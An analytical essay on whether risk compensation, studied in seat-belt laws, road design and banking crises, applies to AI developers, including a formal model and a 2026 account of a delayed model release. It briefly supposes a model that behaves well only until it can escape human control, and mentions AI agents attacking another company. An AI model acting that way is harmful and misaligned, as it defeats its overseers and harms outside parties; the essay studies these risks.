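# Risk compensation and one-shot catastrophe: how far findings from roads and markets apply to advanced AI

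## Risk compensation and catastrophes that can happen only once

Risk compensation is the tendency to take more risk in response to a measure that makes an activity safer. A driver with better brakes may follow the car ahead more closely, and a family may build behind a new levee on land it once thought too likely to flood. *Behavioural Adaptation, Risk Compensation, Risk Homeostasis and Moral Hazard in Traffic Safety* (Vrolix, 2006) cites Gibson and Crooks, who wrote in 1938 that better brakes would not by themselves make driving safer, because drivers would soon learn how much sooner their cars could stop and would leave only the same relative margin as before.

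The economist Sam Peltzman made this idea controversial in 1975 with a study of the first American car safety rules, which from 1966 required manufacturers to fit seat belts, energy-absorbing steering columns, padded instrument panels and similar equipment. Engineering studies implied that a fifth more people would have died on the highways without this equipment. Peltzman projected the death rate forward from the years before the rules, allowing for income, alcohol, speed and the share of young drivers, and compared the projection with the actual death rate. He found no overall reduction in deaths. Crashes had become less deadly for people inside cars, but there were more crashes, and more pedestrians died. He concluded that drivers had offset nearly all of the safety gain by taking more risks.

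Peltzman explained the result with ordinary price theory. Drivers want to stay alive, but they also want what he called driving intensity, meaning speed, thrills and time saved. The price of intensity is a higher risk of death. A seat belt lowers that price because a crash at any given speed is less likely to kill, and people tend to buy more of a good when its price falls. As Vrolix points out, the theory predicts the direction of the response but not its size.

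The psychologist Gerald Wilde went further with his theory of risk homeostasis, in which people have a target level of risk and adjust their behaviour until the risk they feel matches it. A safety device then has no lasting effect unless it changes the target. Most of the evidence is against this theory. Evans and Graham, whose 1991 study Vrolix summarises, pooled traffic deaths from all 50 American states between 1975 and 1987 and found that seat-belt laws cut deaths among car occupants by about 8 percent. They also found signs of compensation in the deaths of other road users. In states where police could enforce the law only after stopping a car for some other offence, deaths rose by 8.7 percent among pedestrians and 14.3 percent among cyclists. This is odd, because weaker enforcement should have led fewer drivers to wear belts and so produced less compensation.

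### How much people take back

The offset is the share of a safety measure's expected benefit that changed behaviour takes back:

offset = (observed losses − predicted losses) ÷ (losses before the measure − predicted losses)

Suppose engineers expect a measure to cut the crashes on a stretch of road from 10 a year to 5, but 6 happen. The measure prevented four crashes instead of the expected five, so the offset is one fifth. If there were still 10 crashes, the offset would be full, and if there were 11, it would be more than full because the road would have been safer without the measure.

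The calculation is only as accurate as the prediction it uses. *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research* (Maheshri and Winston, 2026) compares studies of seat belts by method. Crash tests and analyses of police accident reports find that belts reduce deaths by 40 to 60 percent, while studies of whole states, which also cover drivers who never crash, find a reduction of about 10 percent. Using 45 percent as the predicted reduction and 10 percent as the actual one gives an offset of 78 percent, but that figure is unjustified because the gap mixes two effects. Belted drivers may well drive more aggressively, but people who choose to buckle up are also more cautious to begin with, and analyses of accident reports attribute the benefit of that caution to the belt. Maheshri and Winston also acknowledge that the studies estimate different quantities in different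 settings.

Researchers now broadly agree that people compensate for some safety measures, and that the offset is usually partial. *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data* credits Lave and Weber with raising the possibility in 1970 and reports that most tests have found some offsetting behaviour. In *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, Crandall and Graham (1984) re-examined Peltzman's question with more years of data and more controls, and concluded that the engineering gains "swamp the behavioural responses". Peltzman no longer defends his 1975 estimate. In the interview *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up* (Peltzman and Strong), he called the study "a primitive piece of work" that he would ask an undergraduate to redo. He added that his critics accept the theory and argue about the size of the response in particular cases.

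Protection against financial loss can have the same effect. Insurers call it moral hazard when policyholders take less care because someone else will bear the cost, and an investor who expects a bailout has a reason to hold riskier assets. In both driving and investing, however, losses happen often enough for people to adjust their behavior and for researchers to count the losses.

### From drivers to AI developers

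Some people who study the dangers of AI apply the same reasoning to the companies that build it. They argue that if alignment research, which is work on making AI systems do what their developers and users intend, makes systems look safer, developers may build more capable systems, release them sooner or entrust them with more. The added danger may then cancel the gain in safety. Capability here plays the role that driving intensity plays in the argument about roads. One suggested example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method in which developers train a model on people's ratings of its answers. The method makes models more reliable, and a company that trusts it may release a model it would otherwise have held back. Nobody has measured an offset here, and those who raise the argument generally present it as a possibility, though in formal versions of it safety work can lower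 the chance of survival.

People respond to how safe they feel, and they can feel safer than they are. Vrolix describes a model by Klebelsberg that separates objective safety, the actual protection, from subjective safety, the protection people feel. Traffic becomes more dangerous when subjective safety rises more than objective safety does. For instance, a clearer view at a junction can lead drivers to speed up so much that accidents increase. Alignment work would fit this pattern if it improved a model's everyday behaviour but not its worst behaviour. Testing that uncovers hazards should have the opposite effect, because it lowers developers' confidence and gives them a reason to wait.

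Road research also offers some guidance on when to expect compensation. In a lecture to injury-prevention specialists, Hedlund described people as "using up" added safety by taking more risks. He proposed four conditions, which Vrolix sets out: the user notices the measure, the measure affects the user's task or sense of danger, the user has a motive to change, and the user is free to change. AI developers meet some of these conditions, since they notice improvements in their own models and have commercial and scientific reasons to push further. How free they are depends on regulators, contracts and their own commitments. None of the conditions requires the user to have suffered the loss in question, so all four could be met even for a loss that nobody has suffered.

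### What "one-shot" runs together

A one-shot catastrophe is a disaster after which nobody can try again, so nobody can learn from it. Losing control of an advanced AI system would be one in the worst case, because people could neither shut the system down nor recover their position afterwards. Writers often describe such a disaster with a handful of words as if they were interchangeable, but the words refer to four different properties.

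A disaster is rare if it happens so seldom that records contain few or no cases. It is irreversible if nobody can restore what it destroyed, and global if it affects every group. It is impossible to learn from if nobody gets another chance to apply the lesson. A disaster can be irreversible and global without being impossible to learn from. The extinction of a species is permanent and worldwide, but conservationists apply what they learn from it to other species. A rare disaster is also not necessarily improbable. If a disaster can happen only once because it would leave no survivors, no record that people can read will contain a case of it, whether its probability was small or large.

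| Event | Rare? | Irreversible? | Global? | Impossible to learn from? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car crash | No, across a population | For those who die | No | No |
| Airliner crash | Yes | For those who die | No | No; investigators trace the causes |
| Flood | Yes, in any one place | In part; towns rebuild | No | No, though memory fades |
| Financial crisis | Fairly | Mostly not | Sometimes | No |
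| Nuclear war | No exchange between nuclear powers so far | Largely | Depends on its scale | Depends on who survives |
| Uncontrolled AI | No case of the worst version so far | Yes, in the worst version | Yes, in the worst version | Yes, in the worst version |

The entries for AI describe only the worst case. A smaller failure, such as a system escaping control for a day or damaging a single company, would be much closer to the airliner crash. Nuclear war is the event in the table most like the worst AI case, but a limited exchange could leave governments able to learn from it. Of the six catastrophes, only the one in the bottom row and nuclear war at its most extreme meet the definition of one-shot.

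Risk compensation is hard to measure when accidents are rare. Even the invented road above would provide poor evidence, because a year with an expected five crashes will often have three or seven by chance alone, so a sixth crash isn't a meaningful excess. A researcher would need an expected count of about a hundred to distinguish an excess of one fifth from chance, and would still have to trust the engineers' prediction. Evans and Graham had data on deaths in 50 states over 13 years. Airlines have far fewer crashes, so their investigators study each one at length. For a disaster that has never happened, the offset cannot be calculated because there are no cases to count.

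Irreversibility prevents correction altogether only when the loss falls on everyone who might have responded to it. After a driver dies, other drivers can still take more care, and regulators can still change the rules. Road deaths are irreversible, yet they supply much of the evidence on risk compensation.

If a catastrophe would be global, there is no comparison group for measuring how much alignment research reduces the risk, because there is no second world in which developers did none. The more credible estimates of a safety device's effect compare people who have it with similar people who don't. *AI at the Wheel* (Maheshri, Winston and Wu, 2026) did this for driver assistance technology, such as automatic emergency braking, using records of all vehicles registered in Texas from 2010 to 2018. Manufacturers had added the technology to some versions of a model earlier than to others.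 Even after drivers had adapted to it, the technology lowered the risk of an accident by 11 to 14 percent. This is a net effect, so it doesn't by itself show how much of the benefit drivers' adaptation offset. The estimate required thousands of similar cars without the technology, on the same roads in the same years.

The global reach of a catastrophe also changes who is harmed. Some of the strongest evidence of risk compensation on the roads comes from deaths among pedestrians and cyclists, whom the driver's seat belt did not protect. Unlike a belted driver who hits a pedestrian, an AI developer would suffer from a worldwide disaster too. That gives the developer a reason to be careful, although most of the harm would still fall on people who had no say.

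No one can learn from a catastrophe that can happen only once, so there is no outcome feedback, which is information about a risk that comes from experiencing the loss. People ordinarily rely on this feedback to notice that compensation has gone too far. If drivers overcompensate, deaths rise, and someone eventually sees the figures. If developers overcompensated in the decisive case, neither they nor anyone else would get such figures. Developers would still have handling feedback, which is information from how an activity feels or performs while nothing has gone wrong, such as the grip of the tyres for a driver or a model's good behaviour in ordinary use for a developer.

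How far these findings apply to AI therefore depends on what makes people compensate. If they do so because crashes and losses have taught them how much risk they can take, findings from roads and markets would have little bearing on a disaster that leaves no chance to learn, and developers might take hardly any more risk in response to alignment research. But if feeling safer is enough, risk compensation could apply fully to advanced AI, without the losses from which drivers and investors learn that they have taken too much risk.

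## How feedback shapes risk-taking on roads and in markets

Researchers have offered three main accounts of why drivers take more risk when driving becomes safer. In Gerald Wilde's theory of risk homeostasis, crashes shape how much danger drivers perceive, and drivers adjust their behaviour to bring that danger towards a level they accept. Economists think drivers need only believe that a safety measure has reduced the expected harm from taking risks. The Finnish psychologists Risto Näätänen and Heikki Summala and the Irish psychologist Ray Fuller focused on how driving feels from moment to moment. The accounts differ on what a driver must experience before compensating, and therefore on whether anyone would compensate when the loss has never happened.

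### Wilde's thermostat

Wilde (2011), in *Safety Incentive Programmes*, compares the process to a thermostat, which adjusts a house's heating until the temperature matches the one the owner chose. In Wilde's account, drivers adjust their behaviour in the same way until the risk they perceive matches their target level of risk. They drive faster, more often or with less attention when they perceive less risk than their target, and take more care when they perceive more. Each of these actions carries some chance of a crash, and the actions of all drivers over a year add up to the country's accident rate. That rate then influences the level of risk "perceived by the survivors", and the process starts again.

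People may take a while to notice that the accident rate has changed. Wilde expects this delay to make the rate swing more widely without changing its average, just as a slow or insensitive thermostat does with temperature. Only the target level of risk can change the average because it lies outside the feedback loop. Wilde therefore puts little faith in safer cars and much more in rewards for avoiding accidents. He cites a German scheme that paid truck and van drivers 350 marks for every half-year without a crash that was their fault. Direct accident costs fell to less than a third of their previous level in the first year and stayed there for more than three decades. He also advises companies to keep the qualifying period short, sometimes only a month. Such a bonus gives drivers a regular signal about a loss that most of them would otherwise rarely experience.

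In Wilde's theory, drivers adjust to a new safety measure straight away, before any crash, according to how much safer they think it makes them. If they misjudged it, the accident rate later leads them to correct their estimate. Wilde's favourite example is Sweden, which switched from driving on the left to driving on the right in 1967. Deaths and injuries dropped sharply at first because drivers thought the roads had become very dangerous and took great care. According to Vrolix, the accident rate was back at its previous level after about a year. In this theory, actual risk can stay away from the target only if people go on misjudging it, just as a faulty thermometer would keep a house too hot.

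The main criticism is that Wilde doesn't explain how people set their targets or how a researcher could measure them. If accidents fall after a safety campaign, a supporter can say the campaign lowered the target, and if they don't fall, the supporter can say the target stayed the same. Without a separate measurement of the target, neither result counts against the theory. Critics also point out that Wilde describes the loop for a whole population, while individual drivers do the adapting.

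### Beliefs about danger

In Peltzman's model, a safety device makes it less risky to drive more intensely, but there is no feedback from accidents to drivers. How people drive in the model depends only on how dangerous they believe each way of driving to be.

Suppose a driver believes that a trip carries a 10 in a million chance of death at 60 miles an hour and a 14 in a million chance at 70. The driver would accept an extra 3 in a million to save the time, but driving at 70 adds 4, so the driver stays at 60. Now suppose the driver gets a seat belt and believes it halves the danger at any speed. The believed chances fall to 5 and 7 in a million, so driving at 70 adds only 2, and the driver speeds up. If the driver's beliefs are accurate, the final risk is 7 in a million, which is lower than the original 10 but higher than the 5 that engineers would have predicted at the old speed. The faster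 driving offsets two fifths of the predicted reduction in risk.

This calculation doesn't depend on a crash having happened. Someone who took the figures from a leaflet would make the same choice as someone who had learned them from years of accident reports. If the belt did nothing but the driver believed it worked, the driver would still speed up and the risk would rise to 14 in a million. The model includes no way for the driver to discover the mistake.

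Critics complain that this kind of model is too flexible. In *Risk homeostasis theory*, Hoyes discusses O'Neill's 1977 version, which treats accidents as a negative utility, a loss measured in the same units as the benefits of driving. He finds it almost impossible to derive testable hypotheses from such models and doubts that anyone could verify them. Researchers cannot observe how much a driver values saving ten minutes or fears an injury, so they can choose values that fit almost any response. The model also assumes that drivers are completely rational.

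Some evidence suggests that believing they are safer can be enough to make people take more risks. A seat belt doesn't change the way a car handles, and it does nothing noticeable until there is a crash. ISHN's *Does feeling safe make us more reckless* describes a Dutch experiment on real roads in which people who habitually refused to wear seat belts put them on at the experimenter's request. They then drove faster, followed other cars more closely and braked later when approaching an obstacle than they had without the belt. This is only modest support because habitual refusers may be unusual, and they knew they were taking part in an experiment. Results from ordinary traffic point the other way. When Newfoundland began to enforce its seat-belt law, belt use rose from 16 to 77 percent, but driving there changed much as it did in Nova Scotia, which had no such law. The only difference was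 that Newfoundlanders slowed down on expressways.

### The feel of driving

Näätänen and Summala observed that most drivers feel no danger most of the time. In their zero-risk theory, drivers want to arrive, and often also to hurry, show off or enjoy themselves, so they go faster until some fear holds them back. In *The zero-risk theory and overtaking decisions*, they add that experience moves the point at which fear begins. A driver who has often overtaken in a small gap without incident no longer finds the gap frightening. Driving becomes a habit, and the margins become too short. In this account, a better road or car leads to higher speeds because they feel just as comfortable. The theory also explains why speed limits save lives, since the limits prevent drivers from turning every improvement into speed.

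Fuller proposed that drivers keep the difficulty of driving, rather than its risk, at a level they prefer, mainly by choosing their speed. Driving feels harder as the demands of the road, the traffic and the car's speed get closer to the limit of the driver's capability. If engineers widen a lane, the task becomes easier, and drivers speed up until it is about as hard as before, without needing to estimate their chance of dying.

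Some of the best evidence for these accounts comes from Wilde, who uses it to support his own theory. In New South Wales, cars went 3.2 kilometres an hour faster for every extra 30 centimetres of lane width. In Finland, highway engineers put reflector posts on randomly selected stretches of road totalling 548 kilometres and left another 586 kilometres without them. Drivers went faster in the dark on the roads with posts, and there was no sign of fewer accidents per kilometre. Drivers could see the posts, or feel the room in a wider lane, on their first trip, long before they could have learned from accident figures how much safety they had gained.

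Feedback from how the car handles also explains why drivers compensate more for some safety devices than for others. Lund and O'Neill proposed in 1986 that people would respond mainly to measures that prevent crashes, because those measures usually change how the car performs. Drivers can feel better brakes at the next junction, but they get no feedback from an airbag until it inflates. Vrolix reports that Sagberg and colleagues reached the same conclusion about antilock brakes and airbags in 1997, and that Harless and Hoffer found stronger evidence of compensation for studded snow tyres than for measures that only reduce injuries. German taxis with antilock brakes had no fewer accidents than taxis without them, and their drivers were more careless.

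Criticism of both theories resembles criticism of Wilde's. Researchers infer the preferred difficulty from the speed a driver chooses, then use it to explain that speed. The fear threshold in the zero-risk theory is just as hard to observe independently. The theories also conflict over whether drivers monitor difficulty all the time, as Fuller thought, or notice danger only once it passes a threshold.

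### How rarely a driver sees a death

It seems natural to assume that road users get frequent and rapid feedback about risk. The official American statistics suggest otherwise. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026), from the federal agency responsible for road safety, puts the death rate for 2025 at 1.10 per 100 million vehicle miles, down from 1.19 in 2024. That is one death for every 91 million miles. Assuming that an average driver covers 13,000 miles a year:

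91 million miles ÷ 13,000 miles a year ≈ 7,000 years

An average driver would therefore have to drive for about 7,000 years to cover the distance that corresponds to one death. This figure is rough because the rate includes passengers, pedestrians and cyclists, and several drivers can be involved in the same fatal crash. The average driver's wait for a fatal crash is probably somewhat shorter, and the wait is much shorter for people who drive drunk. But even over 60 years of driving, the average driver has only about a 1 percent chance of being in a fatal crash.

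A safety measure that cut deaths by a tenth would lengthen a driver's average wait for a fatal crash from about 7,000 years to about 7,800. No driver could notice that difference from experience, or notice if careless driving cancelled half of the benefit. Minor crashes are more common, but at roughly one every ten years they are still too rare for a driver to learn much from them about a particular change of habit.

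The country as a whole gets far more feedback about crashes than any one driver does. NHTSA estimates that 36,640 people died on American roads in 2025, about 100 a day, and officials, insurers and journalists can see a change in that figure within months. If the accident rate corrects drivers in the way Wilde describes, it must do so mostly through news, insurance premiums, policing and new laws. Drivers' own experience gives them almost all handling feedback, and most of it is reassuring. A person who follows too closely for 20 years without a crash has made thousands of trips that seem to show the habit is safe.

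### Calm markets before a crash

Investors seem to be in a better position than drivers because prices move every day. Banks and funds use the size of these movements, known as volatility, to decide how much risk they can take. Suppose a fund has $50 million of its own money and a rule that it must not lose more than $10 million on a bad day, defined as a fall of twice the usual daily movement. If prices usually move by 2 percent a day, a bad day is a fall of 4 percent, and the fund may hold $250 million of shares, most of it bought with borrowed money. If the usual movement drops to 1 percent, the same rule allows $500 million.

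By its own measure, the fund is taking no more risk than before. But if prices then fall by 10 percent, it loses all $50 million of its own money instead of half. When many banks and funds follow similar rules, calm markets lead them all to borrow more at the same time. The economist Hyman Minsky used the phrase "stability is destabilizing" to describe this result.

Danielsson, Valenzuela and Zer (2018) tested this idea in *Learning from History*, using data on 60 countries between 1800 and 2010. The data cover 259 banking crises and about 3,700 country-years (a country-year is one country observed for one year). The researchers calculated each year's volatility from monthly share prices, estimated its long-run trend using only information available at the time, and checked whether crises were more likely after volatility had been above or below the trend. After controlling for debt, inflation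 and other conditions, they found that long periods of unusually low volatility predicted crises, but the level of volatility did not.

Danielsson and colleagues found the largest effect when they averaged volatility over five years. A 1 percent fall in volatility below its trend was then associated with a 1.01 percent rise in the probability of a banking crisis, compared with 0.64 percent for one-year averages and 0.84 percent for ten-year averages. If these rises are in percentage points, as estimates from this kind of regression usually are, the five-year effect is large, because a typical rich country has a banking crisis about once in 37 years, or a 2.7 percent chance each year. They suggest that people need several calm years before they change their expectations, and that after a very long calm, low volatility seems normal and no longer encourages extra risk-taking.

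They also looked for the steps between calm and crisis. After long calm periods, lending grew excessively in data on 37 countries from the 1960s onwards, and financial firms increased their leverage, the ratio of their assets to their own capital, in data on 31 countries from the 1980s onwards. These shorter records can't establish that the same process operated in the nineteenth century, when far fewer people had access to stock markets, and the link between calm and crises was weaker in the earlier periods. Calm is not a safety measure, so the study can't be used to calculate how much of a measure's benefit is offset by extra risk-taking. It does capture the response to feeling safe, which is the part of risk compensation that matters most for this comparison.

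Daily price movements give banks accurate feedback about ordinary days but poor feedback about crashes. Banks that treat them as evidence about both take more risk just when a crisis is becoming more likely. Real losses may instead make people more cautious. In the same data, countries that had suffered a banking crisis in the previous five years were less likely to have another, and Danielsson and colleagues think this caution may be the reason. It could also be that the weakest banks had already failed.

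### What it takes to measure an offset

To measure an offset, researchers need many losses to count and a comparison. There are enough American road deaths to meet the first requirement. They fell by about 2,600 between 2024 and 2025, while chance alone would usually change a total of that size by only two or three hundred. But without a comparison, researchers can't tell from the national total whether drivers became more careful, cars became safer or police became stricter.

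Researchers have made comparisons in several ways. The Finnish engineers chose at random which roads would get reflector posts, and the Dutch experimenter compared drivers with themselves. For a national law, researchers usually project what would have happened without it. Harvey and Durbin did this for the British seat-belt law of January 1983 in a 1986 study summarised by Vrolix, using monthly casualty figures from 1969 to 1984. Casualties among car drivers were 23 percent lower than projected. Deaths were 7.8 percent higher among pedestrians and 13.4 percent higher among cyclists, as would be expected if drivers compensated, but Harvey and Durbin noted that other causes could have contributed.

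Banking crises are almost too rare for these methods to handle. Danielsson and colleagues needed two centuries of data, and even then they had too few crises to control for differences between individual countries and years, so they controlled for regions and decades instead.

Researchers could observe how people behave even when a catastrophe can happen only once. They can measure drivers' speeds and following distances without a crash, and in principle they could also record whether AI companies release more capable systems after progress in safety research. It is harder to estimate how much of the safety benefit the change in behaviour cancels out. In the Dutch experiment, belted drivers went faster, but estimating how many extra deaths the added speed would cause requires data from a great many crashes. For AI, nobody has the equivalent data on how much a given increase in capability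 raises the chance of catastrophe.

### What survives when the loss can happen only once

Three of Hedlund's four conditions for risk compensation depend little on outcome feedback. These are that people notice a measure, that it affects them and that they have a motive to change their behaviour. A driver who already wanted to save time can notice new brakes by pressing the pedal or reading the brochure, and can feel safer immediately.

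Feedback from losses matters mainly for the remaining condition, freedom to change. Governments often restrict drivers because they have seen how many people die, and accident figures help them decide where to be strict. Without losses, governments are under less pressure to act, and people may keep a freedom to compensate that they would have lost on the roads. A government can also act on a forecast, but it must then persuade people of the danger without casualty figures.

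People can therefore learn how much risk to take from outcome feedback, handling feedback, and beliefs that come from other sources. Such beliefs can still affect risk-taking when the loss can happen only once. An AI developer can read that a new training method makes models safer and decide to build a more capable one, as the driver in the seat-belt example decided to speed up. But estimates of what a seat belt does rest on thousands of crashes, while beliefs about preventing a catastrophe that has never occurred must rest on theory, tests and smaller failures.

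Handling feedback also remains available, but its value depends on whether ordinary use reveals anything about the worst case. With tyres it usually does, because the grip a driver feels in a bend is the same grip needed in an emergency. In markets it often doesn't, because prices can stay calm while the debts that later cause a crash are growing. A model's good behaviour in everyday use could be like either case. Its developers are right to feel safer if it behaves well for reasons that would still hold when it had the chance to escape human control. If it behaves well only because it has never had that chance, their confidence is misplaced, as a bank's can be after five calm years.

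When a catastrophe can happen only once, people can't learn from its outcome and correct their behaviour, as Wilde's theory requires. In principle, this could leave them too cautious as easily as too bold. If Swedish drivers had been unable to learn how safe their roads were, they might have kept driving slowly for decades. But each uneventful trip also made them more used to the new side of the road, and the zero-risk theory predicts that such trips reduce fear whether or not the danger has gone. Each release that goes well would have the same effect on a developer of advanced AI.

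## How a single developer could compensate without any feedback

The Oxford economist Philip Trammell (2024), in *Notes on risk compensation*, modelled an AI developer that decides once how capable a system to deploy. The system then either causes an existential catastrophe immediately or proves safe. Without feedback from outcomes, the developer can only weigh the gain from a more capable system against the chance of losing everything. It still compensates for safety work by choosing a more capable system, and in the simplest version of the model it compensates so much that safety work increases the risk of catastrophe.

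### One choice, made once

People outside the company first do an amount of safety work, S. The developer sees how much they have done and then chooses C, the capability it deploys, which covers both how powerful the system is and how widely people use it. C = 0 stands for the most capable system that carries no risk. The probability of survival is

P = exp(−C/S)

where exp(0) is 1 and exp(−1) is about 0.37. Survival is certain when C is zero and becomes less likely as C grows. For any given C above zero, more safety work makes survival more likely.

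The developer counts a catastrophe as a payoff of zero. If the system proves safe, the payoff is C + k. Trammell measures capability by what it is worth to the developer, so each extra unit of C adds one unit of payoff. The constant k is how much better the developer considers life without the risky AI than a catastrophe. The expected payoff is therefore

P × (C + k) = exp(−C/S) × (C + k)

To find the best choice, take the derivative with respect to C and set it to zero:

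exp(−C/S) × [1 − (C + k)/S] = 0

The exponential is never zero, so the bracket must be. That gives C + k = S, or

C = S − k

If S is smaller than k, the best choice is C = 0, and the developer deploys nothing risky. If S is larger, putting this choice into the survival formula gives

P = exp(−(S − k)/S) = exp(−(1 − k/S))

When k is positive, k/S shrinks as S grows, so more safety work lowers the probability of survival from 100 percent towards exp(−1), or about 37 percent.

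As in Peltzman's model of drivers, no past outcome enters the calculation, only what the developer believes and wants.

### The numbers when k is 1

The table shows what happens when k = 1, first with no limit on C and then with a cap of 3.

| Safety work (S) | Capability, no cap | Survival, no cap | Capability, cap of 3 | Survival, cap of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 0 | 100% |
| 2 | 1 | 61% | 1 | 61% |
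| 4 | 3 | 47% | 3 | 47% |
| 6 | 5 | 43% | 3 | 61% |
| 10 | 9 | 41% | 3 | 74% |

Suppose researchers double their safety work from 2 to 4. If the developer kept C at 1, survival would rise from 61 to 78 percent, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 39 to 22 percent. Instead, the developer raises C to 3, so survival falls to 47 percent and the chance of catastrophe rises to 53 percent. The offset is (53 − 22) ÷ (39 − 22), or about 1.8.

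The developer's choice makes sense by its own standards. Its expected payoff rises from 1.21 to 1.89, whereas it would have risen only to 1.56 if C had stayed at 1. But other people may place a higher value on what they already have. Someone who gains as much as the developer from each unit of capability, but whose k is 10, has an expected payoff of 6.7 before the extra safety work and 6.1 after it. In this example, the extra work harms everyone whose k is above about 6.

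One commenter on Trammell's post doubted that preferences differ this much, and thought that people who build AI and people who work on its safety want similar things but mainly disagree about how large the danger is. Trammell thought they probably differ in both their preferences and their estimates of the danger, since a person who cares mostly about the next few decades has more reason to gamble than one who cares about the distant future.

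### The price of capabilities

In Peltzman's account, a seat belt makes driving fast less dangerous. Here, with more safety work, a given increase in capability likewise reduces the chance of survival by less. If S doubles, the developer can double C without making catastrophe any more likely.

Trammell compares the developer to a shopper who buys carrots and potatoes. If a government pays for a better way of growing carrots and they become cheaper, the shopper will probably buy more carrots, but may buy more, fewer or the same number of potatoes, depending on how well one vegetable replaces the other. Carrots stand for capability, potatoes for survival, and the better growing method for safety work, which may therefore fail to make survival more likely.

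The developer's response depends on the size of k. The developer keeps raising C until the next small increase would reduce survival by the same proportion as it would raise the payoff. Per unit of C, survival falls by a proportion of 1/S and the payoff rises by a proportion of 1/(C + k). When S doubles, each small increase in C reduces survival by half as large a proportion, so the developer raises C until C + k has doubled too.

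If k is zero, doubling C + k doubles C. C/S stays the same, so survival stays at 37 percent and the offset is complete. If k is 1, doubling C + k from 2 to 4 triples C from 1 to 3, so survival falls. A developer with a negative k would think life without AI worse than a catastrophe. It would already be taking enormous risks, and safety work would improve its odds of survival. With k = −1, doubling S from 2 to 4 raises survival from 22 to 29 percent.

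These results depend on the kind of safety work. Some research might make a modest system much safer while doing little for a very powerful one. A developer would then gain a larger increase in the chance of survival by giving up a given amount of capability, and Trammell advises safety researchers who worry about compensation to prefer such research. Research that makes the most powerful systems safe enough to release instead lets a developer add capability with a smaller loss in the chance of survival. Every kind of safety work does this over some range of capability, because survival is already certain at C = 0, so the benefit of safety work must grow, at least on average, as C rises from zero.

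The amounts also depend on the formula for survival, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than any of the percentages. If P = 1 − C²/S, a developer with k = 0 always ends up with a 67 percent chance of survival, so the offset is again full. With k = 1, doubling S from 2 to 4 lowers survival only from 85 to 81 percent. If P = S/(C + S), the expected payoff keeps rising with C whenever S is larger than k, so the developer has no best choice unless something else limits C. Trammell's claim that the results also hold for this formula therefore isn't quite right.

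### When the developer runs out of room

The model's least realistic assumption is that C is unlimited. More capable systems cost more to build and run, and at some point even a perfectly safe one would not be worth its cost. Trammell therefore caps C at the capability the developer would choose if safety were no concern.

As safety work increases, survival falls and then rises. With a cap of 3 and k = 1, the developer reaches the limit when S is 4. Any further safety work goes entirely into survival, because the developer can no longer offset it. By S = 6, survival has returned to the 61 percent it had at S = 2, and at S = 10 it is 74 percent.

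Aviation has probably followed this path. If planes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first planes, hardly anyone would fly and few people would die in crashes. Early improvements made flying worthwhile and so led to more crashes. Later ones made each flight much safer, and airlines had little reason to offset them by flying less carefully, since recklessness would save passengers only a few minutes. Motor racing is different because a little more speed can win a race, and Trammell reports especially strong evidence of compensation in NASCAR.

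He also compares heroin with alcohol. Far fewer people use heroin, presumably because it is so dangerous. If someone made it as safe as alcohol, many more people would probably use it, and it might kill more people than it does now. This thought experiment suggests that more than full offsets are most likely where fear is holding people back the most.

Because of the cap in the table, the developer's compensation cancels more than the whole benefit just below S = 4 and none of it just above. Trammell finds this sudden change implausible and expects compensation to fade gradually near the limit.

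### Larger stakes

A developer with more to lose takes less risk at any given level of safety work. For example, if S is 4 and there is no cap, raising k from 1 to 3 lowers the developer's choice of C from 3 to 1 and increases survival from 47 to 78 percent. But this doesn't necessarily mean that the developer compensates less.

But that more careful developer also responds more strongly to further safety work, because it has more caution to give up. If S rises from 4 to 5, survival falls by about 2 percentage points when k is 1 and by about 11 points, from 78 to 67 percent, when k is 3. Survival is still higher with the larger k at every level of S, although the difference shrinks as S grows.

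For a one-shot catastrophe, k is likely to be large for anyone who values humanity's survival and not only their own. Larger stakes justify more caution to begin with, but the developer could still compensate.

### Delays before the developer responds

Compensation also depends on timing. If the developer has already committed to C = 1 when researchers raise S from 2 to 4, that deployment has a 78 percent chance of ending well. Trammell gives this delay in adjusting as one reason measured offsets are usually partial.

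If drivers take a year to adjust to a safety measure, every trip in that year is safer. When a catastrophe can happen only once, a delay protects people only if the dangerous deployment comes before the developer has adjusted. Developers who read safety research years before they build the dangerous system have plenty of time to adjust their plans to it. Delays can also mislead researchers, because a company that hasn't sped up a month after a safety paper may still do so later.

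Trammell omits the possibility that a developer will cut its own safety work because others are doing it, which economists call crowding out. That would reduce the benefit of outside research even if C never changed.

### Was anyone holding back?

In the model, a developer more than fully compensates only if it prefers life without the risky AI to a catastrophe and is holding capability far below the cap because of safety concerns. Most people would grant the first condition. Another commenter on the post denied the second, arguing that AI companies in 2024 weren't holding back much and might go on at full speed until they either succeeded or caused a disaster. If so, safety work could not encourage them to speed up and would simply make survival more likely.

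Trammell agreed that there was little restraint at the time and said he didn't know enough about AI to judge how large the effect would be. He expected the condition to become more relevant later. Systems in 2024 were neither very capable nor very dangerous, so companies had little reason to hold back for safety. They would have a reason to hold back if a system offered enormous benefits but carried a large risk.

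The events of 2026 provide a first check on whether companies withheld capability for safety reasons and released it when safeguards improved, but they can't show whether the chance of survival fell.

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its rules for dangerous capabilities, makes the development and release of a model depend on safeguards. On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its next model, Astra, had reached the "Critical" level in cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the framework required the company to slow development until it had the right safeguards. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, confirmed the rating. A model at this level can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each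 step.

OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened its protections. It then decided the safeguards were good enough and announced a release, but kept the most advanced cybersecurity functions for a small group of testers, planning to extend them later to people doing defensive work. The general version went to selected organisations on 3 September and was due to reach paying customers within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

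This restraint came at a cost to OpenAI. According to Fortune (2026), the company regards sales of defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring used about 20 percent as much computing power as running the monitored models. It also reports great cost and delays to the company's research, partly because OpenAI was responding to its agents' attack on the AI company Hugging Face in July.

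Because of the attack, it is hard to tell how much of the delay was a response to an incident and how much to a forecast. But OpenAI based the Critical rating on tests in which Astra broke into a protected browser and operating system, not on any harm Astra had caused. The company held back because of what the model could do, much as the developer in Trammell's model does.

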